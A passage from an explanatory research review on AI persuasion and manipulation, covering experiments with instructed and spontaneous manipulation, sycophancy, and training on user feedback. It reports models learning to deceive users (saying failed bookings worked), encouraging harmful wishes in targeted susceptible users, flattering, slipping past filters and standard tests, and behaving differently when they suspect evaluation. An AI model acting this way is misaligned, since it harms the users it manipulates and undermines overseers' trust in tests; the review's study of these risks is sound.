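Following the advice did not measurably improve people's well-being. Right after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower on a combined measure of well-being than those who had discussed hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who said they had followed advice did feel better than those who hadn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. They may have been more motivated from the start, or more inclined to give the researchers good news. About 6% to 8% of participants got meaningfully worse on short questionnaires for depression and anxiety, at similar rates whatever they had discussed.

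So the AI seems to have influenced what people did without helping or harming them on average. The fact that many people follow advice is no evidence that it is good. The lack of harm here also doesn't show that people would have rejected harmful advice, since they were offered almost none. A filter checked every reply and blocked those it judged harmful, which would otherwise have reached 22 of the 2,302 participants.

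### Checking what people did

Purchase records can replace self-reports. In *The Effect of Inflation Uncertainty on Household Expectations and Spending*, Kostyshyna and Petersen (2024) showed households inflation statistics in a survey, then used purchase records to track what they bought over the following year. Greater uncertainty about inflation reduced their spending throughout that year. The method didn't rely on people remembering or admitting what they had bought, and it would also work for measuring the effect of a chatbot's advice.

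The closest equivalent for AI comes from a wealth management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. In *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, Baldinger (2026) linked investors' trades to their questions and the AI's answers. Adopting the assistant increased investment in index funds relative to individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points. It also reduced the return investors lost through poor diversification by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by 1.01 points among those with less diversified portfolios.

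These investors were risking their own money, and the change was apparently good for them. But they chose when to start using the assistant, and may have done so because they had just decided to reorganise their investments. Baldinger compared changes in adopters' portfolios with changes in other investors' portfolios over the same period, which removes stable differences between investors and the effects of market swings but doesn't rule out this explanation.

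### Why the stakes stay small

Partly for ethical reasons, Luettgau and colleagues ran only a single session with a general sample and told participants to treat the AI's advice with caution. To find out whether a chatbot can persuade people to give up their savings, a researcher would have to let some participants lose them. Studies of manipulation therefore use small sums and invented charities and products, and Google DeepMind's petition, investment and supplement tasks stay within similar limits. Researchers can use such studies to show that people comply with a request, but not to observe serious harm.

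Small stakes could make people look more compliant than they would be if they had more to lose. Giving up 21 pence to end a conversation pleasantly is an easy choice, while someone about to move £20,000 has a reason to wait or ask someone they trust. The advice study offers some evidence that compliance doesn't drop steeply as stakes rise. Participants followed advice with greater consequences about as often as trivial advice, and even among those who called their problem very severe, 62% said they had followed it. But the researchers didn't assign the stakes at random, and the filter had removed the most dangerous suggestions, so "high stakes" probably meant something like a difficult talk with a manager.

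Small stakes could also make people look more resistant than they are, because a participant who doesn't care about the outcome has little reason to listen. Many manipulative tactics rely on emotions such as fear or hope. False urgency is unlikely to frighten someone who could lose only a pound, but it might frighten someone who believes that a thief is emptying their bank account. A chatbot can't exploit the hope of a cure in a healthy participant who is choosing between two made-up supplements.

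When a stranger makes a single request for a large sum, the first error is probably larger. Researchers could test this with a lottery. Instead of paying everyone £1, they could tell participants that one in a hundred will receive £100, minus whatever share they choose to donate. The average cost per participant would be the same, but each person would be deciding how much of £100 to give away, rather than £1. If the larger sum halved the AI's effect as a share of the bonus, about 450 people in each of four groups (persuasive or neutral conversation, £1 or £100) would be enough to detect the halving. This assumes a standard deviation of 40% of the bonus, roughly what the donation study's intervals imply.

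Even £100 of a researcher's money is a much smaller stake than someone's own pension, but a fraudster can start with a favour about as small as the ones in these studies and ask for a little more each week. Short studies end too early to show whether people who agree to the first request go on to agree to the tenth.

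## Do models manipulate when nobody tells them to?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers told a model to persuade participants, much as a fraudster would tell a chatbot to get people's money. But most people who talk to an assistant use one that nobody has told to change their minds. What we can learn about them from the experiments depends on how a model behaves without such instructions.

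| The model's instructions | Invented example | What an experiment can show |
|---|---|---|
| A goal and manipulative tactics | Turn the user against the policy, and make them feel guilty if they hesitate | What the model can do for someone who wants to manipulate people |
| A hidden goal only | Turn the user against the policy | What it can do for someone who wants a result and leaves the method open |
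| No persuasive goal | Help the user with their questions | How it treats ordinary users |

Influence by a model with a persuasive goal is instructed persuasion, whether or not the instructions also list tactics. If a model manipulates people without having any such goal, the manipulation is spontaneous. The number of people it affects depends on two separate quantities:

people manipulated = conversations × propensity × efficacy

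Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, measured here as the share of conversations that contain them. Efficacy is how much its conversations change beliefs or actions, measured here as the share of conversations containing those tactics in which they work. Suppose a model manipulates in every conversation when researchers tell it to, and succeeds in one out of ten. A million such conversations would manipulate 100,000 people. If the model used the same tactics in one conversation in a thousand without being told to, and they worked just as often, a million ordinary conversations would manipulate 100 people. An experiment that instructs the model to manipulate can measure how often the tactics work, but not how often the model would use them without instructions.

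### Nine experiments at Google DeepMind

Akbulut and colleagues measured both quantities in their nine experiments, which extended Google's pre-release study of Gemini 3 Pro to 10,101 people: 3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. About a third of participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another third talked to a model that had the hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, and was told not to invent information or deceive anyone. The rest turned over cards that argued for one side. Comparing the conversations with the cards therefore shows only what a conversation adds to one-sided text, which is less than the conversation's whole effect.

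Participants gave their opinion, either exchanged at least five messages with the model or read the cards, and gave their opinion again. They then had two chances to act on their opinion.

| Subject | Opinion | Commitment in principle | Commitment of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support for a national policy | Sign a petition | Donate part of a bonus to a campaign group |
| Finance | How to split an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one | Ask to speak to a financial adviser | Invest an extra bonus in the chosen split |
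| Health | Preference between two food supplements | Ask to speak to a health adviser | Give up part of a bonus for a trial of the supplement |

The researchers had invented the groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so afterwards.

The researchers counted participants instead of averaging how far their beliefs moved on a 100-point scale. Participants who started neutral or on the model's side counted if their belief grew stronger, and those who started opposed counted if they crossed the midpoint. So someone who moved from 49 to 51 would count, but someone who made the much larger move from 10 to 45 wouldn't.

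| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger belief | Both AI groups above cards | Both above cards, tactics group highest | Goal-only group below cards |
| Changed sides | Both above cards | Both above cards | Tactics group above the other two |
| Commitment in principle | Both above cards | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Commitment of money | No significant difference | Both above cards | No significant difference |

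A developer that tested its model only on health would have found little to worry about, despite much more worrying results in finance. But part of this contrast may come from the cards. The health cards looked like reviews from a focus group and were unusually persuasive, which left the model less room to do better. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable when it discussed health. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its built-in safeguards on medical topics made it duller to talk to.

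Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while most comparisons between the UK and the US showed no significant difference. On policy and health, participants in India were more likely to make both kinds of commitment, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. These comparisons pooled the experimental groups within each country, so they don't show that the AI had more influence in India. People there may have been more willing to sign a petition or give up a bonus, regardless of what they had read.

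### More tactics, but not reliably more influence

To measure propensity, the team had a second language model check every AI reply in the policy experiments for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when the AI was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when the AI was given only the goal. Yet the two groups didn't differ significantly in any policy outcome. In finance and health, telling the AI to manipulate made it more effective on some belief measures but on neither commitment.

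This may be because the arguments accounted for most of the persuasion in both groups, which would fit the evidence that models persuade mainly by supplying facts. Some tactics may also have backfired. Participants were less likely to move toward the model's side when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged another group or cast doubt on the participants' surroundings. But a model may appeal to guilt because the participant is already resisting, so these correlations can't show which tactics work.

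A model that uses few manipulative tactics may still have a lot of influence, and one that barely changes people's opinions may still have tried to manipulate them. Akbulut and colleagues regard the attempt itself as a harm because it disrespects a person's ability to decide for themselves.

Gemini had a covert goal in both AI groups, so the 8.8% doesn't show how often it manipulates people of its own accord. An assistant with no side to argue for has less reason to frighten anyone, which suggests a lower rate in ordinary use. But an ordinary assistant may also lack the instruction not to deceive, which could raise the rate.

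Errors by the model that checks the replies also matter more when manipulation is rare. Suppose it catches 90% of manipulative replies but wrongly flags 5% of innocent ones. The measured rates of 30.3% and 8.8% would then correspond to true rates of about 30% and 4.5%. If only one reply in a thousand were manipulative, about 98% of the flagged replies would be false alarms, and people would have to read all the flagged replies to find the real cases. Adding a group that discussed the same policies with a model that had no goal would at least show how much of the 8.8% comes from giving the model a goal.

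### When a model refuses

The results of an experiment on instructed persuasion also depend on whether the model follows its instructions. In the last of their four experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues used 1,272 people and four models that were then among the most advanced. They allowed the models to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the models were told to argue for the participant's chosen theory.

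| Model | Conversations in which it tried | False claims | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. The model can clearly change beliefs, since it lowered belief in the theory against its instructions, so its result measures its safeguards. A researcher who had tested only GPT-5.2 might have concluded that AI can't spread conspiracy theories, even though someone who wants to spread one can choose another product.

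Among the three models that mostly complied, the most persuasive one made the fewest false claims. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result fits what Hackenburg's team found, that fabricated information adds nothing to persuasion.

The existence of safeguards doesn't show that they work. In an earlier experiment, the standard version of GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, as often as a version trained to drop nearly all its safeguards. Belief in the theory rose by 11.9 points with the standard version and 13.6 with the other, but the difference was not significant.

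In an experiment with 818 people, simply telling standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments did more. When the model argued for conspiracy theories, the share of false claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and belief rose by only 4.6 points. Its arguments against the theories remained about as effective as before, lowering belief by 11.0 points.

The reduction was partly due to the model no longer promoting the theory in 14.8% of conversations. It often ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. Belief must therefore have risen by about 7.8 points in the other 85.2%, since 0.852 × 7.8 − 0.148 × 14.4 is roughly 4.5. So less persuasive arguments account for a little over half of the drop from 11.9 to 4.6, and the model's failure to comply accounts for the rest. Costello and colleagues put more weight on non-compliance.

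The remaining rise shows that a model can mislead people with true statements, by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out context. Even without the accuracy instruction, belief rose by 11.5 points in the most accurate quarter of conversations with standard GPT-4o. A system that checked each claim separately would miss much of this.

The rise in belief barely affected what participants said they would post on social media. After a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, the proportion who said they would share a post supporting the theory rose by 8.8 percentage points, which was not quite statistically significant, and the other models that mostly complied had no greater effect. When the models argued against the theories, that proportion fell by 23.9 points. People may be more careful about a doubtful claim when their name is attached to it.

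### Tests without a persuasive goal

Automated tests are the cheapest way to look for spontaneous manipulation. DarkBench, for example, sends a model a single message and checks the reply for manipulative design patterns, such as flattery or attempts to keep the user talking. Akbulut and colleagues point out that such tests can't measure efficacy, because manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their mind. Tests with simulated users can also misjudge propensity. The model used manipulative tactics more often in artificial conversations generated by Akbulut's team than in conversations with real participants about the same kinds of policies.

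Recent models often suspect that they are being tested, according to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour with real users.

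Experiments with people show that a model can influence opinions without being told to. For *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues asked 616 UK adults whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on an 11-point scale. Some then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. In one group the model had no assigned stance, and in two others it was told to maintain one of the two positions if it could defend it. No version was told to persuade. A control group recorded their views without talking to an AI.

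Participants moved toward whichever position the model had been assigned, but further when that position was the feminist one. They also moved in the feminist direction when the model had no assigned stance, so GPT-4o seems to have a leaning on this subject. This is spontaneous persuasion, but not necessarily manipulation, since the model may have offered good arguments. Even so, someone who assumes that an assistant is neutral will find it hard to allow for its leaning.

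Frantzi and colleagues found no association between sycophancy and opinion change, but nearly all the conversations were sycophantic, which left few others to compare them with. If 95% of their 452 transcripts were sycophantic, only about 23 weren't.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

An AI's bias can also influence people who never asked for its opinion. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant that completed their sentences with a bias for or against social media. They were twice as likely as people without AI to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant, and more likely to hold that opinion afterwards.

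Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this up in two experiments with 2,582 people, published in 2026. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, reports that participants' attitudes moved toward the assistant's position and that most didn't notice its bias or its influence on them. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that the researchers measured the views of 1,097 people weeks before the second experiment. The control group's views hadn't shifted since then, so the attitude change probably wasn't just due to time passing.

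Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, which is equivalent to about 12.5 points out of 100. Openly persuasive conversations achieved 9.4 points in the largest experiment by Hackenburg's team. The autocomplete shift is not trivial for a tool that only finishes sentences, but the topics and scales differ too much to rank the two results.

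People coming to believe what they have just written may explain part of the shift in attitudes, but not all of it, because Scientific American reports that attitudes also shifted among participants who used none of the suggested text. Learning new arguments doesn't fully explain it either, because participants who saw a fixed list of arguments shifted less than those with the assistant, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*.

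Warnings about the bias didn't help, whether they came before or after the task, but Orchinik and Rand's warning nearly halved the effect of a political conversation with an AI. People in a conversation can see that the AI is making a case and can argue with it, while someone choosing their next words is focused on the wording and may not treat a grey suggestion as an argument.

These experiments show that a slanted product can influence people without any attempt to persuade them in conversation. They don't show that ordinary writing assistants are biased about topics such as the death penalty, because the researchers built in the slant. In a real product, the slant could come from a company's decision or, as GPT-4o's leaning on feminism suggests, from an unintended effect of training.

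### Telling users that they are right

The best evidence on how products behave when nobody tells them to manipulate concerns sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 unmodified models 11,587 messages of three kinds and measured how often the replies endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

- On 3,027 general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action in 39% of cases. The models' rate was 48% higher, apparently in percentage points.
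- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.
- On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a signature, the rate was 47%.

These rates leave out replies that neither endorsed nor criticised the action. For harmful acts, a typical model took a clear position on only 1,432 of the 6,560 statements, so it explicitly endorsed roughly 10% of the total. That is still a lot of support for forgery and lying, but much less than half. However, a reply that helps with a plan without commenting on it may also come across as approval, and the 10% figure excludes such replies.

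Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how endorsement affects people. The table compares those who got sycophantic replies with those who got replies expressing disapproval of their behaviour. Both outcomes are on seven-point scales.

| People | Situation | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 804 | Imagined conflict, one reply in a warm or machine-like style | +2.04 | −1.45 |
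| 801 | Imagined conflict, one reply labelled as coming from a person or an AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| 800 | Real conflict from their own past, eight-round chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment. People know more about their own quarrels than about an invented one, so a chatbot's verdict on a real quarrel probably influences them less. Someone who relied only on the imagined conflicts would have overestimated the effect of a real conversation by a factor of two or three.

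The live conversations also used a modified model rather than an ordinary product. Cheng, Lee and colleagues report in their 2025 preprint that they made the model either sycophantic or not, and checked that the sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do. That makes the result more relevant to ordinary use than if the model had been unusually sycophantic.

However, the study had no neutral group, so the gap of 1.04 points can't show how much each model changed people's ratings. If people would have rated themselves 4.6 out of 7 for being right without any advice, the sycophantic model could have raised that to about 5.6 while the critical one had no effect, or the critical model could have lowered it to about 3.6 while the sycophantic one had no effect. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because participants often took neutral replies as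 approval. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues did include a neutral chatbot, and the sycophantic version still left people with stronger intentions to follow its advice.

Whether this counts as manipulation is debatable. The model isn't steering anyone toward a position of its own, but flattery exploits people's wish to be right, and the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Participants often described the sycophantic model as objective or fair.

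A typical persuasion study would miss this kind of influence because it measures how far people move toward a side the researchers chose, while a sycophantic model pushes each person further in the direction they already lean. If half the participants support a policy and become 5 points more favourable to it, and the other half oppose it and become 5 points less favourable, the average treatment effect is zero even though everyone has moved. To detect the influence, researchers would have to measure how far each person moved in the direction they already leaned, and compare that with the same measure in a control group.

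Participants also preferred the replies that made them less willing to apologise. In the live experiment, they rated the sycophantic model's answers about 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions. A developer that trains its models on users' approval may therefore be rewarding sycophancy unintentionally.

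## What happens when systems are trained on users' reactions?

In most experiments so far, the model stayed the same throughout the study. Developers keep training deployed models, however, and some use their users' reactions to do so. This user feedback training adjusts a model to get more approval or use, measured by signals such as ratings, return visits or time spent. A short study can estimate how much a model influences people today, but it can't show how the model will behave after a year of such training, which could produce manipulation even if today's model never manipulates anyone.

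### When influence pays off later

User feedback training often relies on reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to write the kinds of replies that earned a high reward. If the developer counts rewards over a series of turns, training favours whatever leads to the highest total:

total reward = reward in turn 1 + reward in turn 2 + … + reward in turn n

The horizon is the number of turns whose rewards count toward the total. Earlier replies may change a user's beliefs and habits, so a system can raise the total by making the user more likely to give high rewards later.

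Suppose people use an assistant to follow the news, and honest replies earn an average approval of 0.6 in every turn. The assistant could instead use the first turn to persuade users that other news sources are worthless. This puts some people off, so that turn earns only 0.5. But afterwards users have nothing to compare the assistant with, so its replies earn 0.8.

| Horizon | Honest replies | Influence |
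|---|---|---|
| 1 turn | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 turns | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 10 turns | 6.0 | 7.7 |

A researcher who compared honesty with influence over a single turn would find that people prefer honesty, and might conclude that training on approval is safe. But if the training counted ratings over two or more turns, it would favour influence. This only requires training to make a first reply more common when high ratings tend to follow it, and the model doesn't need to plan or want anything.

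The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning assumes a fixed rule for scoring actions, called the reward function. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) lets the rule depend on the person's state of mind, which the system can change. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates this −100 the first time, but it turns him into a believer, and he then rates it +100 each time. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and over any period longer than two steps, the highest-scoring strategy is to convert him.

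They also prove a more general result for systems that can permanently switch a person from one set of preferences to another. If the changed person would give higher average ratings in the long run than the unchanged person ever would, then over a long enough horizon the system gets higher ratings overall by making the switch.

After his conversion, Bob is pleased with the system, so we can't use his satisfaction to judge whether the influence was acceptable. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which version of a person's preferences should count. Each either rewarded some undesirable influence or was so cautious that the system could do very little.

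### Would a shorter horizon help?

The news example suggests a simple remedy, rewarding each reply only for the immediate reaction to it. The first manipulative reply then loses by 0.5 to 0.6, so training discourages it. Carroll and colleagues agree that a short horizon removes some incentives. A system can't learn a ten-step strategy if its training covers only two steps, and it gains nothing from influence that takes effect after the horizon ends.

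But some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces trust later, and only training with a longer horizon would take the lost trust into account. This was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons for its recommendations. Flattery can work the same way. *Position* (2026) argues that the usual training labels, which record someone's preference between two replies within a single session, already favour replies that soothe the user and accept their view of events, even when this leaves the user worse off later.

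The other weakness is that a developer's whole process can have a longer horizon than the training. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden if it exists but the learning method doesn't respond to it. They tested this with a game in which a program either cooperates or defects in each round. Defecting raises the program's reward by 0.5 in the current round but lowers it by 1 in the next. Cooperation represents the unwanted behaviour, because the program gives up reward now to change the conditions in which it will earn reward later.

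Programs whose training counted only the current round almost always learned to defect, as intended. The researchers then trained many such programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. When the groups were large, many programs cooperated, although each one's own training still counted only the current round. This happened because the replacement step responded to the incentive to cooperate, which the training had hidden.

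In a simulated news service, the same kind of selection made the recommender better at predicting clicks, but also made users' interests change faster and further. Because Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that recommendations changed users' interests, it can't show how large the effect would be in reality.

Chatbot developers also choose between versions. A company could train every version on immediate ratings and then keep the one whose users came back most often over a month. If one version had made its users more dependent, the company might keep that version, even though nobody had trained it to create dependence.

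Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving the programs between copies of the environment, so that none of them benefited from its own earlier actions. The method worked well in the game but not in the simulated news service. A chatbot company could do the equivalent by giving each user a different version every day, but then it couldn't measure which version brings people back.

### Training a model on simulated ratings

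Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns from ratings that reward bad behaviour. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and repeated the following steps until ratings stopped rising.

1. The model talks to simulated users, each with an invented problem. The conversations last one or two turns.
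2. Another language model takes each user's point of view and rates the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of the conversations count as a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as a thumbs-down.
4. A training method called KTO makes the model more likely to write replies like those in the first group and less likely to write replies like those in the second.

| Situation | What earned high ratings | What the model learned to do |
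|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling | Encourage the wish and leave out the consequences |
| Booking a ticket when the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error, which the user can't see | Say that the booking worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice about a risky action | The user taking the action and enjoying it | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users take it |
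| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem wanted to take medication from work and sell it. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her on how to avoid being noticed.

Most people would not reward such advice. The researchers therefore ran versions of the therapy experiment in which as few as 2% of the simulated users responded well to harmful encouragement, while the others preferred sound advice. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to the 2% and to treat everyone else properly.

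Some invented ratings show how little a system's average rating can rise when it gives harmful advice only to susceptible users. Suppose most users rate sound advice at 8 and harmful advice at 3, and the susceptible 2% do the reverse. Giving everyone sound advice earns an average of 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 3 = 7.9, while giving the susceptible users harmful advice and everyone else sound advice earns 8.0. A developer watching the average would hardly notice the difference, but training responds to the ratings of individual conversations.

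The model could easily recognise the susceptible users because their descriptions portrayed them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. But it also learned to target them when the descriptions differed only in favourite colour. In another version, the two groups had identical descriptions and opening messages, so the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others. Susceptible users made up half of all users in these follow-up tests, so they were easier to learn about than a 2% minority would be.

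A particular danger of training on users' own ratings is that a model can learn to target individuals. Many developers also pay people to rate replies, but the model usually has no information about the person who will rate it, so it can learn only tactics that work on raters in general. A deployed assistant with a memory may have a lot of information about the user who will rate its reply.

The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often it does so in practice. The booking tool failed every time, and users who took a risky action had a good experience by design. The researchers found similar results with Google's Gemma-2 models, but even the largest, with 27 billion parameters, is small by current standards.

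### What filters and standard tests caught

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix examples of safe behaviour into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harm in the therapy conversations.

The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before the trained model could learn from them. This often helped, but in the booking task the model switched from claiming that failed bookings had worked to raising doubts about the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter detected lies more easily than discouraging questions. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed.

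The manipulative models often scored about the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as they had before the training. When only 2% of users had been susceptible, the models' scores didn't change. The tests didn't include the kinds of users the models had learned to target. Adding the examples of safe behaviour even improved the therapy model's scores, although the model remained harmful.

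A language model that read conversations with users like those in training did recognise the more blatant harm. The developer could run this check, but outside testers usually don't know what the training conversations looked like. Reading a model's written reasoning may not help much either. When the researchers had a trained model reason before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

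The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten turns, but the training was too unstable to produce more harm than a horizon of one or two. Their results therefore demonstrate the danger of influence that is rewarded immediately, but not of the slower kind in the news example. Later work has made longer horizons more practical. *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) describes training on users' reactions at the end of a conversation, with a search through ways the conversation could continue. This increased engagement in two tasks, emotional support and persuasion for good causes. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports that models can also become misaligned when they compete for an audience.

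### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a deployed product is the update that made GPT-4o overly sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also thought the ratings probably contributed to the increase in sycophancy, because users can favour agreeable replies. It found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect. OpenAI didn't report results for each change separately, so we don't know how much of the increase came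 from the ratings.

OpenAI's pre-release checks had mostly looked good, but none of the tests the company used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. The small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released it.

The trial wasn't an independent check on the training, because both relied on users' reactions. A model that has learned to please users will do well in a trial that measures whether users are pleased. Counting how often the model endorsed a bad plan would have been more informative.

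The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had decided something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company noticed and reversed the problem quickly, but the problem was easy to notice. If the update had flattered only 2% of users, far fewer people would have complained.

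The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This resembles the clickbait example more than the news assistant example. It is evidence that short horizons aren't a complete remedy, but it is little evidence of what training with long horizons would do.

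### Training for engagement

Companies that run social chatbots have published more direct results, because keeping people talking is often their stated goal. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system at Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. The researchers trained a scoring model on users' behaviour, such as whether someone answered a message or asked for a different one. The chatbot then used the scores to choose between draft replies, as in the later experiment by Hackenburg's team.

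Conversations became up to 70% longer, and over 30% more users were retained. Conversations grew longer with more training data, with no sign of levelling off at 24 million examples.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a model to earn more of the heart emojis that users can add to a reply. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week. In a randomised test with at least a million messages per version, the most strongly trained version received 28% more hearts, an increase from about 10 to 13 per 10,000 replies. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

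The training also had side effects. Users often give a heart when they say goodbye, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who hadn't finished talking. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%, compared with 4% for a more mildly trained version. Unwanted goodbyes are harmless and easy to spot, but if users had tended to give hearts to replies that made them feel they needed nobody else, the same training could have made those replies more common.

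A later Meta project took this problem into account. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 generations of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their main reward came from trained raters who chose the more engaging of two replies. They decided against rewarding the model directly for predicted user reactions, partly because people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. They used these predictions only to help choose training examples.

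Seven of the eight versions that Meta released after the public launch increased use in week-long randomised tests. The largest gain was a 19.4% rise in how much active users engaged. With the exception, version 12, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%, even though a scoring model had rated its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons. Training had raised that rate through errors in the scoring model instead of by making the replies more engaging. Meta now treats a rate above 65% as a warning.

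The project also shows that training can have a short horizon while selection has a longer one. The training improved one reply at a time, but the company judged each version by a week of use. The company released only eight versions, so this selection was much weaker than in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues. Selection would be stronger if companies automatically tested hundreds of versions and judged them by months of use.

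The three projects show that training on reactions can change how much people use a chatbot, but not that the chatbots manipulated anyone. The results concern use and ratings, and people also talk longer to a character that is funnier or better at staying in its role. Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. That is a reason to investigate, but such platforms may also attract more vulnerable users.

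### How strong is the incentive in practice?

Ratings are usually one reward among several. When Han and colleagues trained on hearts, they gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7, safety 0.3 and hearts at most 0.3, so hearts made up at most 23% of the total weight. OpenAI also rewards replies for being correct, safe and in line with its published rules. These other rewards should make extreme manipulation less likely, because a reply that encouraged theft would lose more reward for safety than it gained for approval. They offer less protection against a reply that is accurate and safe but slightly too flattering. The GPT-4o update shows that the balance between rewards can shift without the developer noticing.

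Companies also try to reduce sycophancy directly. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, and that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even if users liked the model in trials. If such measures work, a future model could manipulate people less than the model in an older study, and that study's results would overstate the risk. This is more likely for behaviour that developers measure, such as open flattery, than for subtle influence on a few users.

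Simulated users may be easier to fool than people. When a language model plays the customer, the experiment ends once it accepts a false booking confirmation. A real customer would find out at the airport and may never trust the assistant again. Williams and colleagues respond that real people can be misled too. They cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which the stakes were lower than in the therapy conversations, but training on judgements from human raters taught models to convince people that wrong answers were right.

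Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build long-term measures of users' well-being into training. This would expose harms that a one-turn rating misses, such as growing isolation. But it would also reward models for effects that take longer to appear, which can include changes in users' own standards. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a woman called Alice asks an assistant to help her eat more healthily. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than continually encouraging her to eat well. If the measure of well-being is what Alice says about her life six months later, the assistant could score highly by lowering her standards. Medical records would be harder to influence than her own account, but many parts of well-being have no such record.

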